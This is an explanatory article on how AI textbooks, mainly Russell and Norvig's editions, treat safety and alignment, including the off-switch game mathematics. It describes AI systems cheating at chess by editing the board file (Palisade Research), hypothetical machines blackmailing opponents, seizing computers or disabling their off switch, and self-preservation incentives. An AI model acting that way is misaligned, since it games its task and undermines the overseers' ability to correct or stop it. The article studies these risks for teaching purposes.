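# Safety and alignment in standard AI, machine learning and reinforcement learning textbooks

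## How safety content in a textbook is identified and counted

A general artificial intelligence (AI) textbook introduces university students to the whole field or to one of its large branches, such as machine learning. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. AI alignment, a part of AI safety, is the study of whether a system pursues what the people it serves actually want. Some standard textbooks cover these subjects in a chapter, some in a few paragraphs, and some only under technical names such as robustness.

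Textbook content matters because teachers plan courses around textbooks and students form their first picture of the field from them. *Analysis of Motivations in Machine Learning Textbooks* (Malik, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) draws this point from earlier research on textbooks. Sometimes the influence is formal, as at George Mason University, where the reading for a doctoral qualifying exam in AI consists of chapters from a single book. Class time is also short. The latest curriculum recommendations from the ACM and the IEEE, the main professional bodies of computing, add a core unit called "Applications and Societal Impact", for which they suggest three hours, according to *AI Toolkit* (2025). A student on such a course may read little about safety outside the assigned book.

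### The books and the reasons for choosing them

George Mason assigns Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which has the best-documented readership of any book considered here. InformIT's *Artificial Intelligence*, a sales page for the second edition, claimed that over 600 universities in 60 countries had used the first. A post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation, put the number at 1,200 universities and called the book "by far the dominant textbook in the field" (MIRI, 2013). CERN's *Russell, Stuart*, a biography, gives over 1,400 universities in 128 countries, and Norvig's website currently gives "1,500+ universities".

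These numbers call for some caution because they come from the authors and the publisher, or from people who are probably repeating their figures, and none comes with a list of universities. They are also counts of institutions, so a university where one lecturer assigns two chapters adds as much to the total as one where every computing student buys the book.

Open Syllabus, a project that collects course outlines from the public web and counts the books on them, could provide an independent check. Study International printed what it describes as the project's top twenty for 2026. The list includes no AI textbooks, and its only computing title is *Introduction to Algorithms*, with 9,785 appearances. It therefore gives at most an upper limit for Russell and Norvig's textbook of roughly 9,300 syllabuses, the count for the last book listed. Even that limit is doubtful, because the last four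 entries contain two pairs of identical counts.

The other books are included mainly for the branch of the field that each one covers. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* is the standard introduction to systems that learn from reward. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* is a general textbook like Russell and Norvig's. It is free to read online, and University of the People requires it for an AI course, though one course doesn't show how widely the book is used. *Deep Learning*, by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, complements Christopher Bishop's writing on pattern recognition and neural networks. Kevin Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning* treats learning as reasoning under uncertainty. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* is a recent book with a chapter on ethics, and Dan Jurafsky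 and James Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* covers the language models behind today's chatbots.

### Four kinds of safety content

All of these books use a few basic terms. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a delivery robot or software that books flights. Its objective is what it tries to bring about, which designers usually express as a number to make as large or as small as possible. A reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and a reinforcement learning agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Training data are the examples from which a system learns, such as photographs labeled with their contents.

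Value alignment is agreement between the objective a machine pursues and what the people it serves want. For example, a music app that picks songs to keep people listening longer is badly aligned for someone using it to fall asleep, even if it succeeds in keeping them listening.

Reward misspecification is a narrower subject than alignment. It means that the written reward or objective omits or distorts what its designer wanted. For example, a call centre might pay staff for every call they close. An employee who then hangs up on difficult callers is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the written reward in a way the designer did not intend. Misspecification is one cause of poor alignment, but a textbook can cover reward design at length as an engineering problem without discussing whose wishes the reward should express.

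Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those in training. For example, a robust car camera system that learned road signs from summer photographs should still read a sign half covered in snow. The snow is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. If somebody instead designs a small sticker that makes the camera misread the sign, the altered sign is an adversarial example.

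The last kind, risks from advanced AI, concerns large-scale harm from systems so capable that people might struggle to correct or stop them. For example, suppose an office assistant program has the company's passwords, and its owner decides to switch it off halfway through a job. If the program's objective rewards only finishing the job, disabling the switch improves its score.

### What is measured in each book

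The same six measures apply to every book.

1. **Dedicated pages.** These are pages in a section whose main subject is one of the four kinds of content; a passing mention does not count. Their share is the number of dedicated pages divided by the number of pages of main text, which runs from the start of the first chapter to the start of the appendices. Subtracting the page on which a section starts from the page on which the next heading starts gives its length.
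2. **Place.** Material in an opening chapter reaches nearly everyone who uses the book, whereas a closing chapter is easy to drop when term runs short. Where such material belongs is a matter of dispute: Joshua Eckroth, in *Blue Sky Ideas in Artificial Intelligence Education* (2017), wants ethics throughout the curriculum, and Poole and Mackworth put social impact in every chapter.
3. **Voice.** Authors can assert that a problem is real, or they can report that certain other people think so. A 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*, draws exactly this contrast between the third edition of Russell and Norvig, which surveyed what various scholars had said, and the fourth, which raises the alignment problem in the "authorial voice".
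4. **Mathematics or an algorithm.** An equation, a proof or pseudocode counts only if it bears on the safety problem itself. Equations elsewhere in the chapter don't.
5. **Exercises.** Problems matter because they are what students practise and what examiners can readily set.
6. **Change since the previous edition.** This covers new and deleted sections, and also changes of definition.

The first measure is in some ways the crudest, though it looks the most objective. Headings rarely fall at the top of a page, so subtracting page numbers can give a length that is wrong by up to a page in either direction. This hardly matters for a chapter, but it is an error of up to a third for a three-page section, and much safety material comes in sections about that long.

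Page counts also miss any change that has no section of its own. Pearson's *Artificial Intelligence*, the publisher's page for the US version of the fourth edition, says that the definition of an AI system now allows for an agent that is unsure of the true objectives of the people it works for. That is arguably a bigger change than another ten pages on ethics would have been, though the definition might take up only a paragraph. The other measures are partly meant to catch such changes.

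### How counts mislead

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that sorted 69,290 research papers, put ethics and fairness in one class, misalignment and the dangers of frontier systems in a second, and truthfulness, reliability and explainability in a third. It kept the third class separate because both the ethics and safety communities claim that work, and to avoid counting general gains in reliability as safety research. The second class, safety, is deliberately narrow; the study notes that the *International AI Safety Report* also covers malicious use and risks to society as a whole.

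A textbook chapter on adversarial examples may never mention safety, and its writers may think of the subject as a puzzle about how neural networks generalise. Leaving the chapter out would ignore techniques that safety researchers use, but including it in a single total would suggest a concern with safety that its writers never expressed. It is better to count the four kinds of content separately, so that readers who don't regard robustness as safety can disregard that figure. In older statistics texts, "robust" often means resistant to outliers, the few extreme values that can distort an estimate, so the word alone doesn't identify safety content.

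Ethics chapters can lead to overcounting, because much of such a chapter may deal with privacy, bias or the future of work, which are not among the four subjects. In the Global Edition of Russell and Norvig, for example, the chapter "Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI" has 31 pages, 19 of them in its ethics section. None of the chapter's section headings contains the word "safety". Counting the whole chapter would give 2.9 per cent of the main text, and counting only the ethics section would give 1.8 per cent. Both figures are too high if the ethics section also deals with privacy and fairness.

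A keyword search can miss relevant sections and return irrelevant ones. The Global Edition has a section called "Unknown Preferences" and another on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Both bear directly on value alignment, but a search of the headings for "safety" or "alignment" would find neither. Searching for "alignment" also produces false hits, because in machine translation the word means matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation.

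Chapter names can vary between versions of the same book. For the US version, Pearson lists the chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety as "Philosophy and Ethics of AI", without the safety. The differences in numbering are more serious. Chapter 18 is "Multiagent Decision Making" in the US version and "Probabilistic Programming" in the Global Edition, which also contains a chapter, "Knowledge in Learning", that Pearson's list lacks. The Global Edition starts its first chapter on page 19. Chapter and page references are therefore unclear unless the reader knows which version they refer to, and someone comparing two editions can mistake a difference between printings for different markets for a change from one edition to the next.

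Exercises are also hard to count. According to Pearson's page, the book's interactive student exercises are on a website that the authors maintain, so a chapter with no printed problems may still have exercises online.

The measures above describe only what a textbook contains, and students may not be assigned all of it. For example, a course at North Dakota State University assigns only parts of some Russell and Norvig chapters, including two sections of the chapter on knowledge representation.

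### Earlier counts

There seems to be no published count of safety content across AI textbooks. The closest studies examined courses, or examined textbooks for other purposes. Two of the course studies focused on ethics. *Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (2023) analysed the topics of 166 courses at 105 universities, and *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses*, by Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues, examined how far syllabuses in computing programmes included ethics.

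Yang, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Analyzing the Alignment between AI Curriculum and AI Textbooks through Text Mining*, did work on textbooks, though the alignment in their title is the fit between a book and a curriculum. They weighted words by a standard formula:

weight = (share of a document's words that are the term) × ln(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the term)

The formula picks out words that distinguish one text from the rest, so it would be a poor way to count safety content. If every book in the set contains the word "safety", the logarithm is ln 1, which is zero, and the word has zero weight in every book, no matter how many pages a book spends on safety.

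The closest precedent is a study by Malik and colleagues of how textbooks motivate people to learn machine learning. They searched Google for introductory textbooks, kept those that were free online and covered regression (predicting a number from data), and settled on ten after a machine learning educator had reviewed the list. The books date from 1997 to 2025 and are identified only as T1 to T10. Two researchers, an educator and a research assistant, each independently coded the introductions of two books. They then discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they had 14 stable codes, eight that emerged from the texts and six from earlier literature, which they applied to the remaining eight books. A passage could receive several codes, and the researchers calculated the number of coded instances per 1,000 words of each introduction.

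The table shows seven of the 14 codes. The averages are simple means of the ten published rates, with any blank entry counted as zero.

| Code | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average of the ten books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning topics | 1.2 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| Current successes | 0.6 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Applications | 0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Learning goals | 0.3 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Field-wide problems | 0 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
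| Future trends | 0 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Limitations of particular methods | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

"Field-wide problems" is the code that most resembles safety, and nine of the ten introductions have some of it. But Malik and colleagues define it as broad difficulties that go beyond any single system, such as bias, generalisation and reproducibility. Generalisation is related to robustness, but reproducibility, whether other researchers can obtain the same result, has little to do with any of the four kinds of safety content. The average also depends heavily on one book, T5 from 2016, and falls to about 0.8 without it. The study's example from T5 is the difficulty of turning tacit human knowledge into a form a computer can process. Writing down what people value is difficult in much the same way, but nothing suggests that T5 makes this connection.

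A higher rate would not necessarily mean much either, because the introductions are short. The published rates for T8 are all close to multiples of 0.67, which suggests a text of about 1,500 words. If so, its score of 0.7 for field-wide problems represents a single passage. The study does not report how often the two coders agreed, so it is unclear how likely another pair of readers would be to code that passage differently.

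The study shows how a scheme built for one purpose can hide material relevant to another. One introduction includes a question that the researchers paraphrase as "what if AI could transcend its current capabilities?" This may be the closest any of their examples comes to advanced AI, and they classified it as a curiosity prompt. The sample also excludes commercial textbooks and every chapter after the first, so it misses any safety content in them. The same procedure applied to Russell and Norvig would have picked up the short section on risks and benefits in chapter 1 but missed everything in chapter 28.

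## Russell and Norvig: how the framing changed over four editions

The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) ended with a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded. The fourth edition (published in 2020, copyright 2021) raises the subject within its first five pages. In 2010, Russell and Norvig presented the danger of AI as one of several possible consequences of success. They now trace it to a flaw in how the field, including their own textbook, has defined an intelligent machine.

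### A question at the back of the book

The first edition ends with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, Russell traces the question to a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist confuses a panel of eminent colleagues by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. Russell thought that someone could ask the leading figures in AI much the same thing, and he and Norvig wrote the section a few years later. By his account, they pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. Russell wrote this more than twenty years later, when he was a prominent advocate of AI safety and may have been tempted to find foresight in his early work. His account is easier to believe because he claims hardly any.

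For the second edition, in 2003, Russell and Norvig added a section on the ethical implications of AI. They mentioned it in one line of the preface, at the end of a list of almost entirely technical changes, on topics such as planning algorithms and Bayesian networks. In the same preface, they defined AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions. This definition does not address where an agent's goals come from or whether they are the right ones. Russell and Norvig kept it word for word in the preface to the third edition.

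The third edition came out in 2009 with a 2010 date. Its six-page section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence", covers six risks, which MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) summarises. People might lose their jobs to automation, have too much or too little leisure, or lose their sense of being unique. Someone might use AI for undesirable ends, and its use might make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Russell and Norvig give each of these five risks a paragraph or two, and give three and a half pages to the sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

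Their question in those pages is whether an AI system is any more dangerous than ordinary software. They describe three ways in which one could go wrong:

- **It could be mistaken about the state of the world.** A missile defence system might detect an attack that is not happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions of people.
- **It could have the wrong utility function,** which is the formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. Suppose designers instruct a system to minimise human suffering, added up over time. People will find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the best plan by this measure is to kill everyone as soon as possible.
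- **Its learning function could lead it to develop behaviour that nobody intended.**

Russell and Norvig thought unintended learning was the most serious of these and the only one unique to AI, so they covered it in the most depth. They gave less attention to the wrong utility function, a clear case of reward misspecification, which became the centre of their argument ten years later.

Most of what Russell and Norvig wrote about learning reports other people's views. They quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design still better machines. Such a machine, he wrote, would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That proviso is the most important part of the sentence for a discussion of safety, but other writers sometimes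 drop it. A reader commenting on *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 LessWrong post, pointed out that it was missing from Wikipedia and from a page of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI).

Russell and Norvig then turn to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, who held that designers should build in friendliness, a desire not to harm humans, from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They reject a fixed utility function because circumstances and values change. If somebody in 1800 had built a very powerful AI with the morals of the day, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote away from women. But they also see danger in a utility function that can change. A machine might learn that people consider it acceptable to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains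 are so primitive, and conclude that it may kill humans because their brains are primitive compared with its own.

This comes close to Russell and Norvig's 2020 case against fixed objectives, although the remedy is different. In 2010 they described the challenge as one of mechanism design, meaning the design of rules under which agents with their own interests produce a good overall result. They wanted a system of checks and balances in which utility functions could change and still remain friendly. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that Yudkowsky had claimed no such thing. Someone replied that beginners didn't need every term to be technically exact. The commenter answered that Russell and Norvig had spent five pages of an earlier chapter explaining mechanism design, and concluded that they had either misread Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without saying so. The objection seems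 reasonable. It also shows that when a textbook discusses risk through other people's work, students can't easily tell which opinions are the textbook's own.

Russell and Norvig also state some views of their own in the third edition, so it is slightly too simple to say that the third edition surveys opinions and the fourth states them. They give the example about suffering in their own voice, and also warn that a program needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself, even if its owner only wants it to play chess. In the first chapter, they mention Friendly AI (p. 27), call it "a concern" and refer readers to chapter 26. In the acknowledgements, they list Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, another researcher whose warnings they report, among people who made especially helpful comments.

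The question from 1995 is still in the third edition, as a section called "What If AI Does Succeed?" that takes up the last two pages before the appendices. The fourth edition has no section with that title. Its final chapter has sections on AI components and AI architectures, and the discussion of risks that might come with success is in chapter 1.

### Russell's change of mind

According to Russell, most of the people who had begun to worry about superhuman AI by 2010 were outside mainstream AI research. In 2013 he organised a panel on the impacts of AI at IJCAI, a major AI conference, and became convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried out his ideas on a mostly retired, non-scientific audience at Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had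 sent a message saying it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. People would panic, he said, yet the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had caused hardly any reaction.

In 2014 Russell made a more technical case in an online debate about the dangers of AI. He wrote that the worry was machines making very good decisions, not machines becoming conscious and turning evil. A "good" decision here is one that scores highly on a utility function, which a human designer presumably wrote. He argued that this function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. He added that a sufficiently capable system will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its function is, since both are useful for almost any purpose. Russell called on the field to make value alignment an "intrinsic part" of its mainstream agenda.

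His own textbook at the time was an example of the opposite. It covered the risks in "Philosophical Foundations", the second to last of its 27 chapters. Each chapter needed about a week of lectures, so the whole book took two semesters, and a lecturer with one semester had to leave out about half.

### The argument against the standard model

The fourth edition was the first in which Russell could act on his call. In its preface, he and Norvig say they no longer assume that the objective is fixed and known to the system, and they give their reasons in section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines".

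Russell and Norvig begin with the approach they want to replace, which they call the standard model. In this model, AI researchers have concentrated on building agents that do the right thing, and whoever supplies the objective decides what the right thing is. Other disciplines use the same model, so any flaw in it would not be limited to AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists maximise utility or some measure of social welfare.

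Russell and Norvig object to the assumption that people can give the machine a complete objective. The assumption holds for chess, or for finding the shortest path on a map, because the objective comes with the task. It is harder to specify an objective for a self-driving car. Even "reach the destination safely" is incomplete, because every road carries some risk of injury and a car designed only for safety would stay in the garage. Designers therefore have to trade progress against risk. They also have to decide how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for the sake of its passengers.

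An engineer could answer that such trade-offs are routine. Suppose the designers score each trip as its length in minutes plus the probability of an injury multiplied by some weight. If the weight is enormous, the car never leaves the garage, and if it is tiny, the car speeds past schools, but testing can find a setting in between that most people would accept. Testing can't so easily find a consideration that nobody thought of. If the designers forget about the passengers' comfort, the formula gives it a weight of zero, and the car will brake harshly just to save a second. This is why the word "complete" matters so much in Russell and Norvig's argument.

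Russell and Norvig next point out that in a laboratory or simulator, where AI systems have spent most of the field's history, engineers can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. A deployed system has already done its damage by the time they correct it. Russell and Norvig add that the more intelligent the system is, the worse the consequences of a wrong objective will be. This is too strong as a general rule. A navigation app with a slightly wrong objective doesn't become more harmful just because it finds routes faster. The rule holds when extra ability gives the machine new options that its designers never considered, as in their chess example.

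### Chess beyond the board

Russell and Norvig argue that even chess, where the objective comes with the game, could be unsafe if the machine could reason and act outside the board. It might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, bribe audience members to rustle while the opponent is thinking, or take over other computers to get more processing power. They write that this behaviour would follow from making victory the machine's only objective and would not be a malfunction.

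In the third edition, Russell and Norvig credited the chess example to Omohundro, who "hypothesizes that even an innocuous chess program could pose a risk to society". They placed it beside Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might seize all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. In the fourth edition, they present the dangerous chess player as their own argument, without naming Omohundro.

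In a similar case in 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win at chess against a much stronger engine and let them run commands on the computer hosting the game. Some of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. One method was to edit the file that recorded the pieces' positions.

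A machine whose only objective is to win will cheat whenever cheating gives it a better chance than honest play, however small the difference. Against an engine it can't beat, cheating improves its chances a lot. To that extent the experiments support Russell and Norvig, with behaviour that many readers in 2020 would have considered far-fetched. They also show how much the circumstances matter, since the models had both a hopeless position and an easy way to cheat. They don't establish how often a model would do the same in ordinary use.

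The match with the textbook's explanation is looser. Russell and Norvig imagine a machine whose designers built it only to win, whereas nobody had built these language models to play chess. The models received their objective as an English sentence, which a person would normally take to mean winning by the rules. A model that cheated might have misunderstood the instruction, but it might also have understood it and cheated anyway, which an account based on incomplete objectives doesn't explain. A machine that was unsure what its user wanted might have asked before changing the file, as Russell and Norvig hope, but the experiments did not compare such a machine with the others.

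Russell and Norvig conclude that designers can't anticipate every way a machine with a fixed objective might misbehave. They propose that the machine pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what those are. Such a machine has reasons to act cautiously, ask permission, learn about people's preferences by watching them, and defer to human control. Ultimately, they want machines that are "provably beneficial" to people.

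The first half of this conclusion is easier to accept than the second. A machine that learns preferences from behaviour needs a designer to supply a rule for interpreting that behaviour. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives another chess example, in which a player makes a losing move. A machine that assumes people act perfectly rationally would infer that the player wanted to lose. A faulty rule for interpreting people can therefore do the same kind of damage as a faulty objective, and designers who adopt the new model still have to get the rule right in advance. They may still be better off, because a machine that remains unsure what people want can accept a correction.

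### Gorillas and King Midas

In section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI", Russell and Norvig apply the argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability. They quote a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing was drawing on Samuel Butler, who had written about the idea in 1863.

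Russell and Norvig call their version of Turing's worry the gorilla problem. About seven million years ago, a now-extinct primate evolved, with one branch of its descendants leading to gorillas and another to humans. Gorillas today have essentially no control over their future, which depends on what humans decide. Russell and Norvig write that if superhuman AI would leave people in the same position, perhaps researchers should stop work on AI and give up the benefits it might bring, an option few textbook authors raise about their own field.

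They don't base their case on the gorilla analogy, and they point out its main weakness, which is that gorillas did not design humans. If a superhuman AI arrived from outer space in a black box, people would be wise to open it with caution. But people design AI systems, so if machines ever took control, the cause would be a design failure, which people can try to understand in advance.

Russell and Norvig cite Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In 1960, after seeing Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to beat its creator, Wiener warned that people who use a machine they can't effectively interfere with "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. Russell and Norvig call this the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and regretted it once he had touched his food and his family. They add that in stories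 about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two.

The gorilla problem (losing control to more capable machines) and the King Midas problem (giving a machine the wrong objective) are separate worries that become serious in combination. A weak machine with the wrong objective is a nuisance that somebody can switch off. A very powerful machine whose objective exactly matched what people want might still leave them with little control, but it would at least use its power on their behalf. In the genie stories, the third wish can undo the first two because the genie still takes orders, whereas a machine with a fixed objective could have a reason to prevent the correction.

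The weakest part of the section is arguably the idea that somebody puts a purpose into the machine. Engineers choose a large neural network's data and training method rather than writing out its behaviour, and they may not know what aims, if any, the trained system actually has. The King Midas problem concerns a badly worded wish, but a trained network could go wrong even if the wording were perfect. The third edition's fear that a learning function might lead to behaviour nobody intended therefore fits such a network at least as well. Russell and Norvig ranked that fear above misspecification in 2010, but in the opening chapter of the fourth edition, misspecification gets nearly all the attention.

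Russell and Norvig end the section by listing where the book uses the new approach: a result about off switches in chapter 16, assistance games in chapter 18, and inverse reinforcement learning in chapter 22. They also say they will discuss two difficulties in chapter 27. The first is that preferences are hard to infer from people's choices, because complicated mental processes connect the two. The second is that people may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group.

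### How much space the new framing takes

The table compares the third and fourth US editions. The third column gives the pages of the whole section when the table of contents lists no page number for the passage itself.

| Edition | Passage | Pages | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | The end of the human race, in 26.3 | within 1034–1040 | 3.5 |
| Third | 27.4, What If AI Does Succeed? | 1051–1053 | 2 |
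| Fourth | 1.1.5, Beneficial machines | within 1–5 | about 1 |
| Fourth | 1.5, Risks and Benefits of AI | 31–34 | 3 |
| Fourth | 16.7, Unknown Preferences | 553–557 | 4 |
| Fourth | 22.6, Apprenticeship and Inverse Reinforcement Learning | 812–815 | 3 |
| Fourth | AI safety, in 27.3 | within 986–1005 | about 3 |

The total for the third edition is 5.5 pages out of 1,052, or 0.5 per cent of the main text. For the fourth it is about 14 pages out of 1,022, or 1.4 per cent. The true figure for the fourth edition is probably a little higher, because the table omits the passage on assistance games, which is part of a 21-page section on game theory. Some readers might prefer a lower figure, because engineers also use inverse reinforcement learning just to avoid the work of writing a reward. Either way, the share has more than doubled but is still very small.

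The last entry is the least certain, because most of the 19-page ethics section covers other subjects. *Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety*, a set of course slides with almost the same title as the chapter, appears to follow the section topic by topic. After some general remarks, the slides cover autonomous weapons, surveillance and privacy, fairness and bias, trust and transparency, the future of work, robot rights and, finally, AI safety. If the seven topics were equally long, safety would have just under three pages. This estimate could well be off by a page or two, but that would change the total by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

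Judging by the slides, the passage on safety is more about engineering than about superintelligence. It starts with the old fear of artificial creatures, as in *Frankenstein*, and moves on to safety engineering, an established discipline from which AI developers could learn. Software engineers have traditionally checked whether a program is correct, meaning that it does what its specification requires. Whether it is safe is a separate matter, since the specification itself may be dangerous. The passage then turns to unintended side effects and a possible remedy called low impact, in which the machine maximises

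score = utility of the outcome − total effect on the world

Suppose a cleaning robot can cross a room fastest by knocking over a vase. Utility alone favours the direct route, but a penalty for breaking the vase may send the robot around it. The robot's effect is hard to measure because a clean floor is also a change to the world. Someone has to decide which changes count, which again requires knowing what people care about. A low-impact penalty also adds a term to the objective but leaves it fixed, so it is a repair to the standard model. The last two warnings in the slides are about harm to everyone else, such as pollution, and about the Midas problem.

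The position of the material changed more than the amount. In the third edition (2010), the main passages began on page 1034. In the fourth (2020), two are in chapter 1, two more are at or near the ends of technical chapters on decisions and on reinforcement learning, and only the safety passage is still at the back. A student on a one-semester course had a good chance of missing the subject in the third edition, but will now meet it unless they skip the introduction. However, the two passages in chapter 1 contain no mathematics, and the fourth edition's contents pages, unlike the third's, list no exercises at the ends of chapters, so a lecturer who wants to set a problem on value alignment has to look in the later chapters or online.

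### Whether the rest of the book changed

Russell and Norvig acknowledge in section 1.5 that the revision has limits. They call it "perhaps unfortunate" that almost all the technical material in the fourth edition still follows the standard model because almost all AI research so far has done so.

The tables of contents support them. The main search chapter has the same six topics in the same order as in 2010. Russell and Norvig merged two planning chapters into one, and none of its section headings concerns a goal that the planner doesn't fully know. The chapter on learning from examples also has no section on uncertain objectives. They introduced the new definition mostly by adding sections to existing chapters. In the chapter on simple decisions, the first six headings are identical in both editions, and "Unknown Preferences" replaces "Decision-Theoretic Expert Systems". In the chapter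 on reinforcement learning, the new section comes between policy search and applications.

The robotics chapter changed more, gaining a seven-page section called "Humans and Robots". Russell and Norvig list Anca Dragan among the book's contributing writers, and she and Russell were co-authors of the 2016 paper behind assistance games. Comparing headings may understate the revision, but Russell and Norvig's own description of the changes suggests that the comparison doesn't miss much.

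One could defend the old chapters as still correct. Russell describes the standard model as an extreme special case of the new one, suitable when people can specify the relevant objective completely. A student who learns to find the shortest path has learned something true, just like a physics student who starts with frictionless surfaces.

Russell also explains when uncertainty about the objective makes a difference to an algorithm. If the machine can never learn more about what people want, it can average over the possibilities and treat the average as a definite objective. For example, suppose a route planner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its passenger is in a hurry and a 40 per cent chance that she would prefer a nice view. The motorway is worth 10 to her if she is in a hurry and 2 if she isn't. The coast road is worth 3 and 8. The averages are

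motorway: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

coast road: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.0

The planner takes the motorway, and an ordinary search algorithm can find that answer. If the planner can ask her whether she is in a hurry, it will choose the motorway if she is and the coast road if she isn't, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 on average. Asking is worthwhile as long as the bother to her amounts to less than 2.4. The ordinary algorithm would never find this plan, because asking wasn't among the actions it searched over.

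The new definition would alter the search and planning chapters wherever the machine can learn about people's preferences while it works. For each area of AI, Russell says, researchers need to decide how to represent the machine's initial uncertainty and how information about preferences reaches it from people. In a 2022 essay, two years after the fourth edition came out, he still listed search, game playing, constraint satisfaction, planning and reinforcement learning as areas to rebuild. Nobody had yet worked out the new versions, so Russell and Norvig could hardly have included them in the textbook. He also criticized the standard model more strongly in the essay, calling it "a mistake", whereas the textbook describes it as "probably not the right model in the long run".

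Students read in the first week that the standard model is inadequate, then spend most of the course learning to build systems that follow it. Some may conclude that the warning is important and that they should help rebuild the field. Others will reasonably judge a topic's importance by how much work they have to do on it, and may give little weight to a page in the introduction.

No fifth edition seems to have been announced. Pearson's page for the Global Edition gives a publication date of July 2024, but that is still the fourth edition. The first four editions came out eight, seven and ten years apart, so a fifth would not be overdue until about 2030. Until it appears, students will be using a book that came out more than two years before ChatGPT.

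## Russell and Norvig: the mathematics of a machine unsure of its objective

Russell and Norvig support their new definition of AI with three technical results, on off switches (section 16.7), assistance games (18.2) and inverse reinforcement learning (22.6). In the Global Edition, these are sections 15.7, 17.2 and 23.6. A reader who knows some algebra and probability can check most of the mathematics by hand. Checking it is worthwhile because the results are narrower than the one-sentence summaries in chapter 1.

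### The hotel booking

In section 16.7, a robot called Robbie has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for its busy owner, Harriet. As far as Robbie can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Robbie can book at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell Harriet its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

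Booking at once is worth 10 on average, the midpoint of the range. If Robbie waits, Harriet will allow the booking only when its value to her is positive. That happens 60 per cent of the time, and the average value is then 30:

value of waiting = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Waiting is better by 8, which is the expected loss that Harriet prevents (a 40 per cent chance of a room worth −20 on average).

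The same reasoning works for any beliefs Robbie might have. Let u be the value of the booking to Harriet and p(u) the probability density that Robbie assigns to it. Then

value of booking = ∫ u p(u) du over negative u + ∫ u p(u) du over positive u

value of waiting = ∫ u p(u) du over positive u

Waiting is never worse than booking, because the integral over negative values is at most zero, and never worse than switching off, because the integral over positive values is at least zero. It ties with booking if there is no chance that Harriet would dislike the room, and with switching off if there is no chance that she would like it. Waiting is therefore strictly better than both exactly when u could be either positive or negative.

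This is the main theorem of *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind section 16.7. The paper compares it to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision maker worse off on average. Harriet's answer is information about whether u is positive. If Robbie treated her answer as random, like a coin that allows the booking 60 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Robbie would do better to disable the switch and book.

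### A dispute over "if and only if"

In chapter 1, Russell and Norvig summarise the theorem by saying that a machine has something to gain from leaving its off switch alone "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". When somebody posted this passage on LessWrong, one reader replied that it was obviously false, because a designer could reward a machine for shutting down, and the machine would then allow the shutdown without being uncertain about anything.

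Other readers answered that the theorem is about a robot whose payoff is the human's payoff. Such a robot gains nothing from being off unless Harriet gains, so its only remaining incentive comes from uncertainty. They conceded that the sentence in chapter 1 should not have been about machines in general. This seems right, since the theorem is correct but the summary is too broad. The "if" half is also slightly wrong, because if Robbie believed the booking was worth between 10 and 60, it would be uncertain how much Harriet wanted the room but would still gain nothing by asking her.

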